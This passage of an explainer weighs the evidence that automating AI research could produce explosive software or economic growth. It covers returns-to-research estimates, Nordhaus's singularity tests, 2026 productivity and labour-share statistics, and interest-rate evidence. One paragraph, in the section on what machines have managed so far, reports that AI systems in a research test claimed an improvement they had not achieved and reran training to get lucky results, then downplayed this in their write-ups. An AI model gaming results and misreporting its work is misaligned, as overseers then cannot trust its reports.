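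Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while the staff of leading AI companies has risen about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings, which gives returns of 1.07.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes with a 50 percent success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributed 46 percent of the growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

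Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Central estimate of returns | 95% range | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. Estimates of efficiency growth alone range from about 9 percent a year, based only on improvements that help models of every size equally, to 3.2-fold a year, based on the prices of openly available models. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

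Returns of 1.07 would also produce a very slow explosion. If efficiency initially doubled in 12 months, and machines did all the research without duplicating any work, its growth rate would take about 11 years to double. With returns of 2 it would double in just under two years, so how far returns exceed the threshold matters much more than whether they exceed it.

### Other estimates, and the experiments they leave out

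Other estimates of the returns collected by Tadepalli are similarly spread out. They are 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) for language models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a range of 1 to 4 and concludes that software is probably improving fast enough for such an explosion.

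Most of these central estimates are above 1, but they may be too high. AI companies hired many more researchers in these years and gave them far more computing power for experiments. Dividing software progress by the growth in staff credits the staff with everything those experiments contributed. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

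As a rough calculation, suppose that researchers and experiments contribute equally to progress, and that computing power for experiments has quadrupled every year. Total research effort then grew faster than staff, which lowers the returns from 1.07 to about 0.82. If better software adds machine researchers but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, only half of the research effort benefits, so the returns that count for the threshold are about 0.41, far too low for an explosion.

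The calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing experiments. Tadepalli cites some estimates that they can't at all and others that they easily can. An AI researcher with better judgement might also need fewer experiments by choosing more useful ones. Until someone measures this, the published returns are closer to an upper estimate for a company with a fixed supply of chips.

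### When fields help one another

But a company's supply of chips can grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Their model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if this loop and the one between fields together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

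This allows an explosion even if no single field could produce one. Suppose the returns are 0.6 in AI software and 0.6 in chip design. When total research effort doubles, software efficiency and chip performance each double 0.6 times. The number of machine researchers depends on both, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is more than enough to double research effort again.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When machines did all software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in other fields, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as machines took over tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's model gives the same result, so the two papers differ mainly on how fast automation will be.

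The six-year figure deserves little weight as a forecast. Ord's argument applies to any result that becomes infinite by a certain date, because the cycles between fields would also have to shrink towards zero. Chip-making equipment is one of the slowest cycles Ord lists. The paper's more useful result is that estimates for AI software alone can miss an explosion that depends on several fields.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop alone could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better AI software, about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for building more chips. These estimates are judgements, and they are not independent of the network model, because two of Davidson's co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, supplied the mathematics behind them.

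The order of the odds makes sense. A factory can make more chips of the same design without new ideas, so the growing difficulty of ideas barely affects it. But building factories takes much longer than changing software, so the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest.

### From AI software to the whole economy

An explosion in AI software would make mental work extremely cheap, but it would not by itself mean explosive growth in output, because most of what people buy also has to be grown, built, transported or tested.

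The economy also has a threshold above which growth accelerates, and Jones's figures give a rough estimate of it. With β at 3, each 1 percent improvement in technology must lead to more than 3 percent more research effort. If machines do the research, the amount of research depends on how much output is available to pay for them. In today's economy, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by only 1.5 percent, which is half the threshold.

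Output rises by more than 3 percent once capital's exponent exceeds two-thirds, which is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.68. Machine workers could raise the exponent that far. So for the economy as a whole, machines must take over much of the ordinary work as well as research, and people must be willing to keep investing in them.

AI software can affect the rest of the economy only through slower, physical steps. Engineers have to test a new battery material in a laboratory and then build a factory that can make it. Doctors have to try a drug on patients and wait to see whether they recover. Suppose developing a drug takes two years of desk research and three years of trials. If AI cuts the desk research to nothing, the drug still takes three years, so each project runs only about 1.7 times as fast. Companies could run more trials at once, but they would need more laboratories,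 doctors and patients.

Machine researchers might also duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower λ. In their review, Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge has grown.

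AI doesn't always have this effect. According to the same review, AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led scientists to do more basic research on proteins whose structure nobody had known. It supplied missing information, whereas a language model mostly makes it easier to write about what is already well documented.

Bazzichi and colleagues add an economic reason for research to become less ambitious. In their model, AI at first encourages companies to combine ideas from distant fields. But it also helps their competitors, so a better product soon overtakes any new one. Under some conditions, once machines do enough of the research, companies return to safer, smaller improvements because a radical invention no longer stays profitable long enough.

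### What machines have managed so far

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a direct test of machine researchers. Epoch AI asked two AI systems to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper, and each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

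OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. With equal training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, although it reported one. Both systems also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups.

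Owen and Bye then tried newer systems whose training data probably included the paper. These did better but still fell short of the original result, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea, not just in having one.

Epoch AI's test measures capability, in Tadepalli's sense. People still had to do some important research tasks, including checking the results. The test doesn't measure how much faster progress becomes as machine researchers multiply, so we can't use it to work out whether the returns to research are above 1. It also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

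Two other tests support the same conclusion. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several recent models compete to improve a training method without internet access. The best attempts worked, but they all used ingredients similar to published ones. A Princeton-based group gave AI systems the same questions as unpublished studies by human researchers, as described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The systems ignored explicit instructions, such as how much time to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

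AI companies describe their own experience more favourably. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol at every stage of development, and that the amount of text AI produces per researcher more than doubled with it. Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. But the amount of text doesn't measure progress, and the small share of decisions people still make can be a weak link if those decisions matter most.

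The measurements are also getting less reliable as the systems improve. METR, whose time horizons Tadepalli used, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Ord adds that a system's time horizon could become infinite if it never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even if it lacked creativity or other abilities the test doesn't cover.

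Mathematics looks very different. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof the same month, along with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

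These proofs refute the idea that machines can only rearrange what people already know. They also show how fast research can go when nothing physical slows it down. The model found the local smoothing proof on October 18, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. Few other fields work like this. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can verify, and that progress may level off where no such check exists.

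We cannot tell from the proofs what the returns to research are, even in mathematics. To estimate them, we would need to know how much computing power each proof took and whether the next equally important proof takes more. A run of famous solutions could mean that machines have overcome the growing difficulty of ideas, or that they have quickly worked through the problems that suit them best.

For the rest of science, the best evidence on bottlenecks comes from a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing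 and checking.

These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses can also be a sign of a productive laboratory. Still, we would expect this pattern if experiments were the bottleneck. For scientists with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a thousand more machine researchers proposing hypotheses would mainly add to it, while machines that could run the experiments would reduce it.

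## Nordhaus's tests and the statistics of 2026

If machines were starting to take over production and research, economic statistics should eventually show it. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived seven tests for this from a simple growth model and applied them to American data. Five were negative. The other two were positive, but the trends were so slow that he put the break in growth about a century away.

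### When better computers speed up growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012. Nordhaus points out that this doesn't by itself imply faster growth for the whole economy, because people still need food and factories still need labour, energy and materials. Rapid progress in computing raises total growth only if information substitutes easily for everything else, with an elasticity of substitution above one. If the elasticity is below one, further progress eventually has little effect on growth.

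The substitution can happen in consumption or in production. In consumption, it would be Baumol's cost disease in reverse, with people spending more and more of their income on the goods that get cheaper. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information goods and not at all in handicrafts, and the elasticity between them is 1.25. Spending on information goods then grows, relative to spending on handicrafts, by

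(1.25 − 1) × 10 = 2.5 percent a year

If information goods start with 2 percent of all spending, their share rises to about 2.6 percent after a decade, and their contribution to consumption growth rises from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points a year. This route is slow, and it could not raise consumption growth above 10 percent a year even if people spent nearly everything on information goods. Because of that limit, Nordhaus (2017), a revision of the paper under the same title, no longer treats this route as a possible singularity.

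Substitution in production has no such ceiling, because information capital (computers, software and the like) is itself something the economy produces. In Nordhaus's model,

output growth = capital share × (improvement in capital + growth in the amount of capital) + labour share × growth in labour

With an elasticity above one, the capital share rises towards 100 percent as capital improves. Labour drops out of the equation, leaving the capital loop, Y = A × K, with A rising every year. Suppose A is 1 and rises by 10 percent a year, people save 20 percent of output, and capital doesn't wear out. Capital then grows by 20 percent a year and output by 30 percent. About seven years later, A has doubled, so capital grows by 40 percent a year and output by 50 percent. Growth keeps accelerating even though technology improves at a constant rate.

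If the elasticity is below one, the capital share falls towards zero instead. Output per person then stops growing, because capital is the only thing that improves in this model.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Nothing dramatic happens for decades, but after about 70 years growth becomes explosive. Wages are growing by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though nearly all income by then goes to the owners of capital. Workers gain because capital can't fully replace them, so an hour of human work becomes more valuable as capital accumulates. In Hanson's model, where machines can do exactly the same jobs as people, wages fall.

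The 70-year estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. By a rough calculation, with an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must increase almost 8,000-fold for the capital share to rise from 40 to 80 percent. That takes about 70 years if the amount of capital grows by 3 percent a year on top of the 10 percent improvement. It takes more than 150 years with an elasticity of 1.1, and about 40 with 1.5. Economists can't measure the elasticity anywhere near precisely enough to tell which of these estimates is right.

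### The seven tests

The first test in the table concerns consumption and the other six concern production.

| Sign to look for | Why it should appear | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending moves to goods that get cheaper | This requires an elasticity above one | Since 1929, such goods have tended to lose share slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Output has to grow faster and faster | 1.3% a year since 1949, slightly less since 1990 | Negative |
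| The capital share rises | It approaches 100% | Up by 0.4 to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Most capital becomes information capital | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | Better capital counts as more capital | The ratio fell in all three periods | Negative |
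| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It approaches 100% | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Each worker has more capital to work with | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. His simulated economy reaches that rate when the capital share passes 80 percent. If the share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it will pass 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years.

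Information capital has further to rise. Counted as the intellectual property in the table plus computers and similar equipment, it rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. If its share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take nearly 140 more years to reach 80 percent.

Slow productivity growth is the most important of the negative results, since no theory allows output per person to explode without rapid productivity growth. The consumption result is much weaker. In the industries Nordhaus measured best, the shift in spending reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and almost all of that came from gasoline. From 1990 to 2013, the years when computers mattered most, spending moved slightly towards goods that were getting cheaper, though the effect could be chance.

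Slow wage growth isn't good evidence against a singularity either, because wages fall in some models of full automation. One of the results in favor of a singularity is mixed, since information-processing equipment's share of all capital fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012.

### What the later versions changed

When the paper appeared in a journal six years later, Nordhaus (2021) still concluded that the singularity was not near, but he had changed the list of production tests. He replaced the ones on capital prices and wages with tests of whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one and whether statisticians are missing a rise in productivity. In the 2017 revision, which already had the new list, four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous, and the same two as before were weakly positive.

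The new elasticity test addresses the central condition directly, but its result is inconclusive. Nordhaus estimated the elasticity from American business data for 1948 to 2014. He got 1.08 when he assumed that technology had improved capital and labour equally, and 0.66 when he allowed it to favour one of them steadily over time. The estimate is therefore above or below the threshold of 1 depending on an assumption that the data can't settle.

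He also estimated how easily information capital replaces other kinds of capital, by comparing the fall in its price with the change in its share. From 1929 to 2015, this elasticity of substitution was well above one for both equipment and intellectual property. But since 2000 it was only 0.71 for information-processing equipment and 0.60 for computers. On those figures, computers were becoming less important to the economy as they got cheaper, at least until 2015.

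### The value of free digital goods

Official statistics value goods at their prices, so a free map or search engine adds nothing to measured consumption. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that statisticians had no good way to measure.

Nordhaus replied that the statistics must capture most of the gain. If free internet services help an airline keep its planes in use, the airline's productivity rises, and the statistics include that increase. They can miss only the gain from technology that consumers use directly, and businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002.

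That part came to about 2.5 percent of output. Nordhaus assumed, as an upper bound, that statisticians were missing 10 percent a year of productivity growth there, and concluded that measured growth in total output would be only 0.025 percentage points too low. This seems to be a slip, because 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points.

In a second calculation, he valued the time people spend online. He assumed that 245 million adults each spend 1.5 hours a day online, that a third of this time is personal, and that the personal time is worth $9 an hour more than whatever they would have done instead. He put the total at $135 billion a year, which would have added 0.04 percentage points to annual growth since 1995. But his assumptions give a total of about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

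Free digital goods therefore matter more than Nordhaus thought. A quarter of a percentage point would be about a fifth of average productivity growth since 1949, but still far too little to hide a singularity. Earlier statistics also missed most of the value of indoor plumbing and antibiotics, so today's omissions would hide an acceleration only if they were growing.

In the revision, Nordhaus added a test for errors in measuring business technology. If statisticians underestimate how much computers have improved, industries that use them will seem to get more output from the same inputs. He checked productivity in narrowly defined industries from 1987 to 2014. The computer and electronics industry was exceptional, with productivity growing 8 percent a year, but he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

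### What the tests can miss

Every test extrapolates from a period in which people still did essential work, and Nordhaus gives an example of why that could mislead. When an airline cuts the number of pilots on a plane from two to one, output per pilot doubles, but when it cuts the number from one to zero, output per pilot becomes infinite. A century of statistics on the first kind of change would not show how close anyone was to the second.

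The elasticity is fixed in the model, so the capital share has to climb for decades before growth takes off. Nordhaus was reassured by this because he expected it to give plenty of warning. But if machines suddenly became able to do a large group of jobs, the elasticity would rise, and the old trend in the capital share would be a poor guide to when growth would take off.

The model also leaves out automated research. Capital improves by 10 percent a year whoever does the inventing, so there is no feedback between machine researchers and better machines. Nordhaus mentions theories in which research makes growth explode, but he says economists have not taken that result seriously, because productivity has not accelerated and the theories ignore diminishing returns to research. In the revision, he describes machines that take over automating tasks and do it faster than new tasks appear. But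 his equations don't include them, so we can't use his tests to judge whether AI research will pass the threshold that Ord and Tadepalli study.

In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions about technological change. The commenter still counted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, and would have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent based on economic arguments of this kind alone. That conclusion is much weaker than "a century or more" and seems closer to what the data can support.

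Hanson took the results as a challenge to people who, like him, expect a break. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, he noted that the model failed four of the six production tests, and that the best estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour were below one. He said it was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity but set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

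Jones and Tonetti's model of automation arguably meets that standard, since it reproduces seventy years of American data and can still end in explosive growth. It does this with an elasticity well below one, because machines take over more and more tasks instead of only getting better at the ones they already do. Nordhaus's central condition therefore holds only in models with a fixed division of tasks between people and machines.

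### The Stanford scoreboard

Nordhaus hoped that others would keep a running score. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now does so every month for the United States. It includes three of his six tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out the other three for different reasons:

- Nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour.
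- The ratio of capital to output could move either way. Companies may build a lot of capital before it does much, but in an economy that grows through automation, each unit of capital should eventually produce more, so the ratio should fall.
- Productivity growth that official accounts miss has no regularly updated series. The Lab plans to add one from GDP-B, its own project.

The objection to the capital-to-output test is a good one, and Nordhaus's own equations support it. Once capital has taken over in his model, each unit produces 10 percent more every year, unless one counts the improvement as extra capital. Higher output per unit lowers the capital-to-output ratio, so the falling ratio that he scored as negative may not be evidence against a singularity.

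Five of the Lab's twelve indicators cover the three tests it kept from Nordhaus, and it added the other seven itself. In July 2026 the scoreboard looked like this:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
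| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of output per hour; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate many ways it could have varied by chance since 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010. They count the evidence as strong if the average for the past year is above 95 percent of the simulations, mild if it is above 80 percent, and contradictory if it is in the bottom fifth.

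This method rates an indicator by how high it is compared with 2010, so an indicator can be rated strong just for continuing an old trend. Both strong indicators were already rising before 2010, and the Lab describes them as continuing their historical trends. They are consistent with machines becoming more important to the economy, but neither shows that anything has changed since companies adopted generative AI.

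Six of the twelve indicators were rated mild or strong. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were unrelated, chance would still produce about two such ratings. The excess may come from the old trends, and several of the indicators are closely related, so the six ratings should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

All three measures of growth are neutral. As in 2015, the composition of capital and income has moved in the direction a singularity requires, but growth hasn't. Two of the mild readings could have simpler causes. Data centres use electricity whether or not they make anyone more productive, and according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), investment in them pushes interest rates up by itself.

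The supply-chain measures come closest to testing the capital loop. They show how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than workers, counting all its suppliers. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no human labour anywhere in the chain. For electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that the industry that makes computers is moving towards production without workers. The highest share in any industry is also below its peak from earlier in the century.

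### Productivity in 2026

American productivity has improved since those ratings. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter. In the third quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020.

A single quarter is weak evidence. The first estimate of the quarterly rate was only 3.6 percent, and the figure for the year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Longer averages are more reliable. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth has therefore recovered, but only to about its long-run average. Manufacturing productivity has grown by just 0.3 percent a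 year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity is small so far and that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

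Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, attribute much of the improvement to software, an older technology. They report that making and using software accounted for about half of American productivity growth and about half of its acceleration after 2017. Companies that produce software make up only about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy, but they contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity. This supports the view that information technology drives growth, but ChatGPT can't have started the acceleration, which began in 2017, because it only came out in November 2022.

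Others see a larger effect. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, he said the data were showing signs of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, output per hour in the information sector has far outpaced both its past trend and the rest of the economy.

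We would expect AI to affect the information sector first, so this is the best evidence that AI has begun to matter. But fast growth in a small sector adds little to total growth. If productivity growth rose by 10 percentage points in industries that make up 6 percent of the economy, total growth would rise by 0.6 points.

For the effect to be larger, the industries that buy AI would have to improve too. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve study, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but it had followed fairly consistent trends in all three groups, with no clear break.

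Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains from AI and expected bigger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. One explanation is that managers overestimate what AI does for them. Another is that the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, and such gains may take longer to appear in a company's accounts.

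### The labour share and the customs duties

The other striking number in 2026 is the labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* announced a record low, and in the third quarter the share fell again, to 52.7 percent. The series goes back to 1947. (Jones's figures for the labour share are higher because he used a different measure.)

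Tariffs may explain part of the recent fall in labor's share of income, which at first sight fits the prediction of Nordhaus's model. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken points out that the bureau divides workers' pay by the full value of output, including customs duties. Those duties go to the government, so neither workers nor owners receive them.

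Suppose businesses produce output worth 100, of which workers get 54 and owners 46. New duties then raise its price to 102. Workers still get 54 and owners 46, but the workers' measured share drops from 54 to 52.9 percent.

Prakken removed taxes on production and imports from the total. By this measure, the labour share fell from about 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but it had not yet fallen further since the launch of ChatGPT. He isn't skeptical of AI in general, and he regards a falling labour share as the surest sign that firms are using AI agents.

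His correction seems right in principle, since the theory behind the test concerns how workers and owners divide what they receive. But his data stop in the first quarter of 2026, so they don't cover the two latest record lows. Most of the long decline also remains after the correction. That decline came before generative AI and could by itself explain the Stanford tracker's strong rating for the capital share, which compares today's level with 2010.

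AI could be having an effect even if the labour share stays stable, because workers whose tasks are weak links can keep their share of income as automation spreads.

### Telling a break from a boom

Strong statistics for a few years could have causes other than a lasting change in growth, most obviously an investment boom. Building data centres adds to output while it lasts, just as building empty offices would. If a company buys foreign servers for $100 million, however, statisticians add $100 million of investment and subtract $100 million of imports, so output rises only when the servers do something useful. Soto and colleagues estimate that spending related to AI contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters.

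Growth would fall back in a boom once companies had built the data centres they wanted, but it would stay high in a real break because the industries that use the data centres would be producing more per hour. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the rest, and whether heavy investment leads to productivity gains. Total factor productivity also helps because it subtracts the contribution of the new equipment. But they warn that it is easy in these accounts to mistake a gain from better technology for one from extra capital, or the reverse.

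Higher profits are harder to distinguish from automation, because both raise the capital share. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, profits per unit of output at American corporations outside finance rose by 18.7 percent, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity at these companies rose by 5 percent. Machines could explain these figures, but so could strong demand that let companies raise prices and make fuller use of their staff.

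To tell these apart, we would need to know what AI costs and who earns the income from it. Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and the rental price of that capital, which together show whether Nordhaus's condition holds. If the rental price falls by half relative to wages, income from AI capital rises by 19 percent relative to total wages when the elasticity is 1.25, but falls by 29 percent when it is 0.5. Profits could also rise only because companies charged more, without any fall in the price of AI.

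Both numbers are currently hard to measure. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, official accounts treat the payment as an operating expense, so the return on the capital it uses is counted as the software company's income. This makes AI look more concentrated in the software industry than it is. A few leading developers also make most of the investment, so national totals mainly reflect what happens inside those companies. The income share would be convincing evidence of a wider change only if it rose among their customers.

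Errors in measured prices could hide a break or exaggerate one. For many services, statisticians calculate output by dividing revenue by a price index. If AI lets a lawyer handle twice as many cases at half the price, revenue stays the same, and the statistics show no gain in output unless the price index captures the fall. Direct counts of output, such as cases closed or houses built, avoid this problem, and an economy growing by 20 percent a year would surely show up in them.

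A real break could also take years to appear. Bontadini and colleagues expect the income share to lag behind the price because firms have to reorganise their work before AI is of much use to them. Their trial price index for AI services suggests that much wider use is coming, but their estimates of how firms substitute one input for another are less encouraging. Those estimates are consistent with an economy held back by weak links and too little reorganisation.

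## What investors and forecasters expect

Statistics can show a break in growth only after it has started. Bond and share prices could give an earlier sign, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future. So far, bond prices don't match what many people at AI companies expect, and professional forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

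Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save for that time and a good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turn this into a test of whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. In the simplest version of their argument,

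real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption per person / σ

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is the return people would want for waiting a year even if they weren't getting richer. σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to consume less in one year and more in another. With impatience at 1 percent and σ at 1, the real rate is 1 percentage point above the growth rate, so growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

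Fear of extinction should raise interest rates too, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither much faster growth nor extinction. Share prices are a worse guide to these expectations. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the company that earns them may not be listed yet.

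Chow and colleagues used survey data from 89 countries to check the link between expected growth and real interest rates. When professional forecasters raised their growth expectations by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, or about half a point on average. At that average, a jump in expected growth to 30 percent would add about 15 points to real rates, if the pattern held so far outside the data. But expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

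### How high rates are

In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of minus 2.4 percent, and at the end of 2022 the US ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent. When Chow and colleagues first published their argument as a blog post in January 2023, they thought that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

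In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He concluded that investors are not strongly confident of 30 percent annual growth in the next 20 or 30 years. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expect growth of 5 percent or the present 2 to 3 percent.

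The point about confidence matters a lot. Suppose growth might jump from 1 to 30 percent a year for the last ten of the next 30 years. With the same values for impatience and σ, the 30-year rate would rise by roughly this much:

| Chance of the jump | Rise in the 30-year real rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 9 |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth has little effect on interest rates because a bond is still worth buying for the other 90 percent of possible futures. Its price falls by less than a tenth, which is a small change in the yearly rate when spread over 30 years. So today's rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely in that period, but they are compatible with odds like the ones Davidson gave in 2021.

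Rates could also stay low even if investors did expect explosive growth. Chow and colleagues mention that new products might keep extra money as valuable to people once they are rich as it was when they were poor. If people care mainly about having more than their neighbours, growth that benefits everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. People might also save more if they thought AI could leave them worse off. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth is not a single thing.

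In Maresca's (2025) model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, interest rates rise even more because people compete to own the wealth that will give them a share of AI's output. This competition could push one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent before the technology arrives. If the model is right, today's much lower rates are stronger evidence that few investors expect transformative AI soon.

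Or investors may be wrong. Anyone sure of that could borrow at today's rates or bet against long-term bonds, which would help correct the price. But such a bet could lose money for years before other investors changed their minds, so markets may be slow to correct a mistake about the distant future.

### What happens to bonds when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The yields on US government bonds (the interest buyers earn by holding them) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

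Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and didn't change significantly around the other 13. Björkegren (2025) built on this test in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

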